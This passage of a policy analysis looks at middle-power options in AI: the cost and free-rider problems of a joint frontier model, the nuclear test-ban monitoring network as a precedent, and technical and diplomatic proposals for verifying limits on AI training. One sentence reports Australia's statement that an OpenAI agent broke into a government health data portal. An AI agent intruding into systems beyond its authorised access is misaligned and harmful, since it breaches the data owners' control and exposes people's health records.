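A more serious problem in practice is that the coalition depends on chips from outside it. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it American. A member that was the only source of chips would still want the project to succeed on good terms, but the US government might prefer the project to fail.

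Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, members would withhold goods that American AI companies need, above all the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia depends on those machines, so it would have a reason to lobby for the project. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet because it would use most of the members' leverage for one purpose. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. European governments may therefore not have full control over the threat.

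### The plans against commercial spending

The five-state programme would cost about $11.7 billion a year. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays more than that, $1.25 billion a month or $15 billion a year, to rent a single cluster from xAI. The programme's annual cost is also less than 2% of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026.

Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion. The training figures exclude staff costs and cover one run, though a developer may need several a year. They may also be much too low, since the projection for 2026 was $1.15 billion, but the paper cites Anthropic's chief executive as expecting $5–10 billion.

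The public computing facilities the plan relies on are also late. The Oxford group counted on five gigafactories by 2027, but Brookings expects the first to start operating only around mid-2028.

The group responds that money isn't the only factor, because DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht replies that the famously low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out earlier experiments, later training, and the AI agents that help with the research. He is probably right about what it takes to reach the frontier, but the Chinese and French models do show that a smaller budget can produce a useful model.

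His own plan comes to $125 billion a year, about 18% of the five companies' combined investment. If the EU paid for all of it, it would cost roughly 0.7% of the EU's annual output, based on figures in Brookings. Governments have borrowed on that scale in emergencies, but changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimity, and repayment of its pandemic borrowing begins in 2028. The project would also start with no customers, whereas a company can expect customers to repay its investment. Leicht thinks governments might have to push their own industries into using the project's models.

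It is far from clear that enough countries would join. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together, but nine months later Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* described the response as "distinctly patchy". Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) is a little more hopeful, citing a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU that called for measures to control frontier models. Britain didn't sign, and signing a statement requires almost nothing of a country.

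The United States could also offer any one member a better separate deal, which is why Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The EU, Japan and South Korea already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, the State Department says Pax Silica members can't be trusted partners while they engage substantively in initiatives with "a competing vision". The implied target is China, but a future administration could apply the same wording to a European frontier project.

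### Waiting for others to pay

If the five states released their model openly, Belgium would do better to stay out. It would get €1,003 million of benefits without paying, whereas joining would cost it €716 million and leave a net gain of only €287 million. Denmark and Finland have the same incentive. Germany and France could still profit by going ahead without them, but if France also stayed out, Germany would have to pay €10 billion for a model worth €7.3 billion to it, and the project would collapse.

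The proposals usually reserve the model for those who pay. Abecassis and colleagues assume for illustration that members would license it, but would let the founders release it openly. Brookings proposes that each participant's rights to infrastructure and intellectual property depend on its contribution, and that major allocations require a supermajority so that no single member could block them. Leicht would let other countries buy guaranteed access one level below the members', but without a vote.

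Exclusion works only if outsiders have no good substitute. Suppose a free Chinese model provides 80% of the same benefits. The joint model then adds only €2.8 billion of value across the five states but costs €10 billion. Even if the club excluded every outsider, its costs would exceed its benefits unless members valued independence for its own sake at €7.2 billion a year or more. Some governments may well value it that highly after the June order, but they should state that amount openly.

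### What a joint project would do for safety

None of these proposals is mainly a safety plan. Their most valuable safety feature is probably that members' evaluators could observe training from the inside, which UK AISI can't do at American companies. A model owned by several governments might also be harder for any one of them to misuse. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract researchers who dislike corporate secrecy, and that rivals would become more responsible to compete for those researchers.

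However, the project would add another developer to the race. Because it would start behind and have impatient governments to satisfy, it would have a strong reason to cut testing short. The pressure would be greatest under Leicht's plan, since he thinks a project that misses the frontier isn't worth pursuing as an answer to dependence on America. Spreading the work over several countries could also make the model weights easier to steal.

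Members-only access would also limit the benefit of safety findings, which do the most good when every developer can use them. The project could publish its safety research while keeping its weights private. The shared research cluster described by Bioni and colleagues avoids most of these problems. It would give safety researchers compute without adding a competitor, and it would cost far less. Members would, however, still depend on foreign frontier models.

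### The rival strategies

Some countries could try to make themselves too useful to cut off. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a strong position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the ones that threaten middle powers most. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI processors need. These positions already exist, so governments don't have to risk hundreds of billions on a new developer.

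A threat to cut off supplies can lose its force once a government carries it out. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recalls that in 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which then built up its own suppliers. Brookings advises against using supply positions to apply pressure at all, and would rather make mutual dependence visible enough that both sides hold back. For countries without such a position, Forethought suggests hosting secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, though the guarantee would still be subject to US law.

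RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by three guest authors, argues for using AI well instead of building it, because a model close to the frontier is good enough for most factories, hospitals and shipyards, and the gains come from fitting it into the work. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada that would buy systems jointly, agree standards, exchange staff and combine UK AISI's testing skills with those of its Canadian counterpart. The money for testing would then go to systems that people in both countries use. This strategy is cheap and could start soon, but it offers less to a power company under attack from someone with a better model than its own.

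Brookings proposes that middle powers cooperate only where they have an advantage, mainly in AI for robots and industry. Hospitals, railways and electricity grids may prefer a supplier subject to a friendly country's laws, even if it charges more. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that would guarantee suppliers €20 billion in annual sales, twice the yearly cost of the five-state programme. Much of that money could come from existing budgets.

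Brookings expects the whole programme to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, which may be close to Leicht's figure. Its advantage is that even a half-finished programme would leave working products and trained people. Abecassis and colleagues claim the same benefit for a joint frontier model that falls short, but they concede that only a competitive model would remove the dependence.

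### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how fast frontier AI advances, how far behind the cheaper models are and how reliable American access is. Winter-Levy and his co-authors define four scenarios by the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. They call the scenarios "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World". In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the motive and the ability to ration its best models.

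The gap looks modest now. Abecassis and colleagues estimate it at three months for some capabilities and more than six months overall, and UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months for hacking. This supports the case for deployment. But the gap could widen if developers stop rivals from training on their models' answers, or if governments ban the release of dangerous open models.

The faster AI improves, the more a given gap matters. Being six months behind is tolerable when models improve slowly, but could be very damaging if AI starts to do most AI research. Fast progress also hurts the joint project, which would spend about two years trying to catch up while the leaders speed up as their own agents improve.

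The evidence on American reliability supports both sides. Washington lifted the June order after 18 days, which suggests that interruptions may be short. But Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that by late May, before any order, a few American firms already had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Regular delays may be more common than complete cut-offs.

A joint frontier model is worth its cost only if cheap open models fall far behind the frontier and access to American models is unreliable. Otherwise, members can run open models or buy American access. The joint model would probably be hardest to build when the coalition most needed it, because a US government willing to cut its allies off from models would probably also stop selling chips to a project meant to replace them.

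This is a reason to buy chips and prepare sites early, while the United States still allows chip sales. Members could use the chips for open models, evaluation and safety research even if they never agreed to build a frontier model.

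## The nuclear test-ban monitoring network

States shared the means of monitoring one another long before they shared AI chips or models. The most developed example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's network for detecting nuclear explosions. Rich and poor countries, including nuclear rivals, host its stations, and every member can access all the data.

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 188 states that have signed it and 179 that have ratified it. It cannot enter into force until all 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and India, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission in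 Vienna, which uses the future organisation's initials, CTBTO, has built most of the monitoring network and runs it provisionally.

### From the stations to the states

The planned network has 321 stations, which use four technologies, and 16 laboratories. The figures below come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A station is certified if it meets the network's technical standards.

| Technology | What it picks up | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
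|---|---|---:|---:|
| Seismic, primary | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | The same, as a supplement | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Total | | 321 | 293 |

When something explodes underground, the shock waves reach different stations at different times. If they travel at 8 km per second and arrive at one station ten seconds before another, the source is about 80 km closer to the first. Comparing arrival times at several stations gives the location.

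The stations send their readings almost immediately to the International Data Centre in Vienna, by satellite, mobile network, internet or landline. Software groups the signals into events, and analysts check and correct the results before the centre issues a bulletin. In 2025 the members' technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the first draft that analysts work from.

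Shock waves can help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but a large chemical explosion can look much like a nuclear one. Radioactive gas leaking from the site is better evidence of a nuclear test. But only 40 of the radionuclide stations are due to have gas detectors, and 26 of these systems had been certified by the end of 2025. The atmosphere also contains a varying background of radioactive xenon, so detecting some isn't proof of a test. The CTBTO has been running mobile detectors in Japan to understand this background better.

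CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the official text, requires the organisation to make raw data, processed data and reports available to all members on equal terms. The centre can tell them where and when an event happened and how strong it was, but the treaty leaves it to each state to judge whether it was a nuclear test.

This rule probably helps keep rivals in the network, since no official in Vienna ever has to accuse one of them. But two governments can read the same record differently, and nobody has the authority to say which is right. Members already have the data, but they will have no right to inspect until the treaty is in force. A suspicious state will then be able to demand an explanation from another within 48 hours, or request an inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve. Up to 40 inspectors could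 search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more.

### What members pay and what hosts supply

Member states contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income, adjusted for differences in membership between the UN and the test-ban organization. The 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, or $139.3 million at the budget's exchange rate of one dollar to the euro. That is less than twice what the Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped American AI testing centre would need.

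Other UN bodies use almost the same scale, so their figures roughly show what the largest contributors owe. The table applies the 2026 rates in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) to the test-ban budget.

| Contributor | Approximate share | Approximate payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 22.0% | $30.6 million |
| China | 20.0% | $27.9 million |
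| Japan | 6.9% | $9.7 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | $7.9 million |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | $5.6 million |
| France | 3.9% | $5.4 million |
| All others | 37.5% | $52.3 million |

A country with a share of 0.01% would pay about $14,000 a year for the same data as the United States. Paying more doesn't give a member more data or more votes in the full conference of members, though it does buy more hours on a EuroHPC machine. Capabilities and payments can matter for seats on the council. At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities, and a region can also consider a state's expertise, its payments and the number of stations it hosts.

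Hosts supply land, staff and access. When the network is complete, 89 states will host facilities, which they own and operate under the organisation's authority. The organisation pays to build and run most of the stations. A host that pays for construction can deduct the cost from what it owes the organisation, up to half its dues each year. For example, a host that owes $1 million a year and builds a station for $2 million pays half its dues for four years.

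For auxiliary seismic stations, the CTBTO pays for any necessary upgrades and for sending the data, but the host has to cover regular maintenance and security. The CTBTO acknowledges that this is a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations don't belong to a larger national network. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have therefore helped to pay for such stations, and two in Indonesia started working again in 2025.

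Members that can afford repairs thus pay for repairs in those that can't, as the theory of weakest links would predict. But the network isn't a pure weakest-link case, because a seismic wave reaches many stations. Losing one station makes the network less sensitive in that region, although it can still detect events there.

Members also have their own reasons to contribute. The stations record earthquakes all the time, and 22 states have agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings. A government in an earthquake zone might want to keep its station running even if it didn't care much about nuclear tests.

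### National technical means

National technical means are a state's own methods of watching others, such as satellites, privately operated sensors and intelligence. The treaty lets a state use what it learns this way as long as the state respects international law, including other states' sovereignty. A state can request an inspection based on its own technical information, the network's data or both. Members may not interfere with one another's lawful national technical means.

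Allowing national means of verification clearly favours states with satellites and large intelligence services. These states also had the most influence over the text. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the five recognised nuclear powers making deals with one another over its scope and verification. Forbidding national means would probably have lost the treaty US support and gained little, since nobody could check whether a government had looked at its own satellite pictures.

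A 2012 report by the US National Academies concluded that the United States could generally monitor nuclear tests better than the shared network because it had specific countries to worry about and the money to watch them closely. American agencies can concentrate on a few test sites, use secret sources and add the network's data to their own, while the network has to cover the whole world evenly from publicly known sites.

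The shared network still gives the United States access and public evidence that it would struggle to get alone. China and Russia host stations, for example at Lanzhou and Norilsk, though an openly American sensor would be unwelcome there. The United States can also cite the network's data in public without exposing a spy or revealing how good its satellites are, and other governments can check the data for themselves.

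### What each can detect

Robert Floyd, the head of CTBTO, puts the network's detection threshold at an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb (*Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, 2026). He has an interest in presenting the network favourably, but in 2012 the National Academies had already put the threshold for seismic detection well below 1,000 tons worldwide. That figure applies to explosions in close contact with the surrounding rock. A state could muffle the shock waves by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, though it would have to dig the cavity without anyone noticing and keep the radioactive gas in. Nobody outside the US government can give a comparable figure for American national means, because their performance is secret.

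The best practical evidence comes from North Korea, which has neither signed the treaty nor allowed a monitoring station on its territory. The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, and Floyd confirms that these included the smallest. This shows that the network can detect tests by a state that refuses to cooperate. It is weaker evidence that the network can detect secret tests, because nobody knows whether it has missed any.

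The gap between shared and national monitoring matters most for very small tests. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. The State Department has raised concerns about the two countries since 2019, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). If the alleged explosions were far below 500 tons, the shared data could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Other governments would then have to decide whether to trust American intelligence that they couldn't examine, which they wouldn't need to do for larger explosions.

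### How smaller states form their own view

Raw data is of little use to a government that can't analyse it, so the CTBTO gives members a software package called "NDC in a box" (NDC stands for national data centre). One version handles shock and sound waves. Another handles radioactivity and includes the same program that analysts in Vienna use to read radiation measurements.

The organisation also supplies computers and teaches people to use them. In 2025 it installed equipment in ten countries, including Yemen, Eswatini and the Solomon Islands. About 560 technical staff, station operators and other experts took part in 24 training events that year. Since 2022 a programme for states without a working centre has helped 17 of them set up or revive one. CTBTO also supported 16 experts from countries such as Kenya, Cuba and Uganda to attend the working group that decides technical questions.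 Members of the AI institutes' network have shared tools, but they haven't given comparable support to members that can't yet run tests themselves.

These figures measure activity and don't show how many of the new centres could spot a suspicious event and defend their conclusion against an American or Russian expert. CTBTO is still assessing the programme's effects. A centre with only one or two trained people may also lose its expertise when they change jobs.

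Using Vienna's software carries the same risk of shared bugs as the AI institutes' common tools. The larger members reduce this risk by developing and sharing their own tools. The American national centre has contributed a program for analysts, which 25 national centres helped to test, and Norway's centre has supplied software and 20 years of archived data. Even with these tools, a small state will seldom match the American analysis, but it can check whether a large explosion happened where and when a powerful state claims, rather than take the claim on trust.

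### When the largest contributor doesn't pay

The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed ratification, decided to keep paying for the monitoring stations but not for on-site inspection work. By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million, according to The Washington Times (2007). That was about a year and a half of its dues, which were then nearly a quarter of a $100 million budget. It is unclear how much of the debt came from the refusal to fund inspection work and how much from late payment of other dues.

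The United States lost its vote. Officials in Vienna warned that they might be unable to complete the network and that other countries might also withhold money. Still, stations continued to open, and the organisation held a large trial inspection in 2014. It planned another for 2026, which it moved to Namibia after Sri Lanka said it could no longer host it. The network is still incomplete almost 20 years after the warning, though probably not only because of a shortage of money.

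Losing a vote is a mild penalty for failing to pay, and the treaty doesn't allow the organisation to withhold data from a member that does so. Free-riding is therefore easier here than on a shared supercomputer. This leniency makes sense because a state that lost access to the data might stop sending data from its own stations, leaving everyone with less.

Unpaid dues are a problem again. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists the United States among 20 states that had paid only part of their 2025 dues by the end of that year. China, Russia, Japan, Germany, France and Britain had paid in full. The organisation collected about 84% of members' 2025 dues, compared with about 94–95% for 2024. If dues cover the whole budget, roughly $22 million was unpaid, probably most of it owed by the United States.

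Members eased the financial pressure by giving up $12.4 million of a surplus from 2022–23, most of it to keep the stations in working order. They also froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, which amounts to a real cut of nearly 6% by 2027 if prices rise by 3% a year. The equipment is wearing out. CTBTO had 62 replacement projects at certified facilities in 2025, and it warns that it can't keep using equipment past its useful life.

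If the United States stopped paying, the other countries could afford the roughly 28% increase in their contributions needed to keep the budget the same. The American sites would be harder to replace than the money, because they include remote places such as Wake Island, Midway and part of Antarctica. But the rest of the network would keep working, and no American official could switch it off. The network's sensitivity would decline over months or years, whereas Anthropic's foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5 in one evening.

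### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The network detected North Korea's nuclear tests from stations abroad because nuclear explosions send shock waves through the ground. A similar network could not detect a secret training run, because training a model produces no such distinctive signal. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that a satellite may detect, but it does so both when training a model and when answering customers' questions. A developer might also divide the training among several sites. Learning what the chips are doing usually requires the consent of whoever controls them.

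Sharing the evidence would also be riskier under an AI agreement. A rival can learn very little about building a bomb from a seismic record, so the host risks little by sending it to almost every country. Detailed records of a training run, however, could reveal the methods that give a company its lead. Developers would strongly resist an agreement that copied the test-ban network's rule of equal access to raw data, and governments worried about proliferation might too.

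The test ban was also easier to define because it covers all nuclear explosions. To show a violation, a state needs to establish only that one took place. An AI agreement would presumably allow most training and restrict only some, perhaps runs above a certain amount of compute. Members would have to revise that limit as developers learned to do more with less compute.

Finally, earthquakes happen every day, so analysts can test the nuclear network by comparing its results with those of other seismologists. A system for monitoring AI would have no such supply of natural events, so its members would have to stage trial violations to find out what it was missing.

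## Proposals for joint monitoring of AI development

Unlike a nuclear test, training a model produces no shock waves that other countries can detect, so states that agreed to limit it would have to admit inspectors or instruments to their data centres. The United States and China could monitor such an agreement best, since they have the engineers, chip designers and intelligence services, but they also have the most to hide. Each would worry that the other's inspectors had come to copy its methods, and smaller states would doubt that either would report its own breaches.

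*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether anyone could verify a limit on AI and, if so, whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Two reports from 2025 are fairly hopeful that verification is technically possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from the research organisation RAND, finds that states could eventually check large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways, although nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the tools. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions but still concludes that states could verify several kinds of agreement if they invested enough in monitoring equipment.

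### The main technical means

Draft agreements usually measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ per second, and a developer gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 100,000 would need seven hours.

| Means | What it can show | Who could supply it now | Main gap |
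|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips exist and who holds them | Chip designers, TSMC, customs offices | Chips sold or smuggled before it began |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Any state with trained engineers, if the host agrees | What the chips are computing |
| Checks on declared training runs | Whether a developer ran the job it declared | Developers have the records, but few outsiders could repeat the work | Jobs on undeclared chips |
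| On-chip reporting | What each chip has done | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei | Trust in the chip's maker |

A registry would list each chip by serial number, and owners would report every sale. This is feasible for new chips because few companies make them, but difficult for older ones. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is 29 times the 10,000 that a cheat would need for the three-day run.

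American export licensing provides the beginnings of a registry. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the US. The Commerce Department learns from licence applications where chips are going, but other governments don't see the applications.

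Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the registry and seal the racks. Monthly visits would still miss a run that takes seven hours, so inspectors would have to leave instruments behind. A power meter shows how hard the machines are working. A network tap, a device on the cables between chips, can help show whether they are training a large model, because chips training one together exchange data constantly, whereas chips answering customers' questions can work in small separate groups. Taps don't need the most advanced components, so many countries could make them and both sides could take them apart to look for tricks.

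To make a training run checkable, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and give inspectors a "hash" of each one. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. It reveals practically nothing about the file's contents, but if the developer later substituted a different file, the hash would no longer match. Inspectors would then choose stretches of the run at random, repeat the calculation from one saved copy to the next, and check whether the results matched.

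If the developer has falsified 1% of the stretches, the chance that 300 random checks all miss the fraud is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors catch it about 95% of the time. If the run has 100,000 stretches, the checks use only 0.3% of the original compute. In practice, different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches, and a developer might be able to hide fraud within that tolerance.

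With on-chip reporting, a chip would keep a log of its work and sign it with a secret key. This could be the cheapest method once the chips were in place, but it requires the user to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors, but the episode suggests that Beijing would distrust an American chip designed to report on its owner.

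The RAND paper proposes combining on-chip features with two kinds of monitoring device separate from the chip and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If a cheater had a 20% chance of defeating each of three independent methods, the chance of defeating all three would be 0.8%. This figure holds only if the methods are independent, and a government that controls the building, the staff and the chip maker might defeat several at once.

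### A coalition led by the United States and China

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more detailed. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available. The institute, a Californian non-profit, thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

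The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 20 times the proposed limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²², so the rule would make a banned run difficult outside monitored facilities, but an owner could still carry out a smaller run there without declaring it as required.

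The draft also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably its weakest part, because a better training method can start as an idea on paper. Scher and colleagues combine legal bans with several kinds of verification, but they accept that new methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

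States that stayed out would have trouble getting AI chips, because members could export them only under monitoring. The draft also allows "protective actions", as a last resort, against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The agreement could therefore be enforced against a small country that had no say in its terms.

The United States and China would presumably pay most of the cost, since they have most of the chips to be monitored. They would also get the most information, because the draft agreement lets members verify compliance through their own intelligence as well as the common system. An Executive Council would oversee the agreement, but a finding against either country would have little effect unless that country accepted it or feared that the other would leave.

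A weak member could check the registry's totals against its own import records, but it would depend on others to learn what happened in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The agreement could give smaller members a larger part in verification by letting them choose which stretches of a training run the inspectors repeat. Choosing takes no special skill, and the two leaders would find it harder to agree privately to overlook each other's breaches. The RAND paper also calls for guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power. These matter because the two leading governments could also use equipment that detects forbidden runs to see what everyone else is doing with their chips.

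### What the two powers have agreed so far

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and, as the Greek outlet InfoCom points out, did not say which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him directly in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After another summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,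 Bessent says* (2026)). China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Each government decides what to tell the other, so none of this is verification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the warning channel to work, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* also quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

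The channel could still be useful as practice. Agreeing on what counts as a serious incident would be a modest start on the shared definitions that a training limit needs, and each side would learn something about the other's honesty from a false or late warning. Third countries may get little from the channel. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal there, and nothing announced about the channel would entitle Australia to a warning.

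Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States issued the new chip rule, which also restricts remote access to some advanced chips and servers. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that two Chinese ministries objected. A registry would make such restrictions easier to enforce, so China might suspect that an American proposal for one was really an export control.

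### Middle powers acting first

Alex Amadori and co-authors proposed in late 2025 that middle powers form a coalition without waiting for the United States and China. Members would restrict dangerous AI research at home and verify one another's compliance. They would then use trade restrictions to press other states to join, and this pressure would grow as more states joined.

About 18% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, is outside the United States and China, according to estimates from Epoch AI and Stanford HAI. Members could test registries, taps and repeat calculations on their part of it, though they would often need the consent of the American companies that own the machines. The great powers would be more likely to accept methods that had already worked in thirty data centres than methods that had only been described in a report.

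The coalition would have much less information about the countries it most wanted to restrain. It could buy satellite images, protect whistleblowers and use its members' positions in the supply chain. For example, an H100 contains five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if South Korea joined and its memory makers shared their sales figures, the coalition could estimate Nvidia's output of AI chips without asking the company. It could not learn from that estimate what the chips were being used to train.

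Members would pay for the monitoring themselves, but the trade restrictions would cost them far more. The restrictions would also encourage free-riding, because a member gains if the pressure works whether or not its own companies gave up their American customers. The United States could offer an exemption to whichever government was suffering most. To prevent this, the coalition could pay the members whose industries bore the losses, mainly the Netherlands and a few others, to stay in.

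Within the coalition, members would have roughly equal standing. They could share the raw data from their own sites and vote on whether a breach had occurred, and a weak member could send its engineers to a partner's data centre. But if they accused the United States or China of a breach, they would be relying on indirect evidence, which the accused could dismiss. The proposal therefore works better for getting the great powers to negotiate than for monitoring them from outside.

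### An international body

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short declaration at the United Nations. The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
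2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Call appeared with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as Hindustan Times (2026) noted, and neither did Japan or South Korea. Only five of the ten members of the AI institutes' network signed. Among the places that matter most to chip production, the Netherlands signed but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan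 did not.

The Call's cautious wording leaves open whether an institution that "enables" verification would send its own inspectors or only approve equipment that states use on each other. The Call gives no thresholds, budget or voting rule. It also refers to capabilities rather than compute, which makes monitoring harder. Inspectors can estimate how much compute a run will use before it starts, but they can find out what a model is able to do only by testing it, when training is finished or well under way. The Call does not propose a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out, although several industry leaders had called for slower development that month.

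Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors check that states have not diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. They report to a board of 35 countries, which decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency keeps most inspection data confidential, so a small member has to rely on its conclusions, whereas members of the test-ban network can analyze the data themselves.

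A more serious problem with the comparison is that the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency on the same model would inspect Finland thoroughly but would see only the sites that the United States chose to offer. The United States and China would also veto any referral to the Security Council that concerned them.

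The body's cost would depend on how much of the checking it did itself. Repeating 0.3% of the work of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would take about 51,000 of them, costing $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. That is 11 times the annual budget of the test-ban organisation. Under the UN scale of assessments, the United States and China would pay 42% of the cost, so the body would depend heavily for funding on the two states it most needed to inspect. Checking only the largest training runs would cost much less.

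### What has followed the Call

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, endorsed exploring such an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that two days after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that states needed ways to see what frontier models can do and to verify one another's commitments. China says the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, but this position doesn't commit it to admitting inspectors.

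Britain prefers to develop standards through the G20, which it chairs in 2027. In November it agreed with Norway to promote more compatible rules, so the two efforts may converge.

The most concrete result was the Paris Call for AI safety. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads on 9 November, and some of them signed it. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the signatory states. The list does not include Britain or Japan, which took part in the meeting, or the United States, although Bessent attended. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the seven companies involved.

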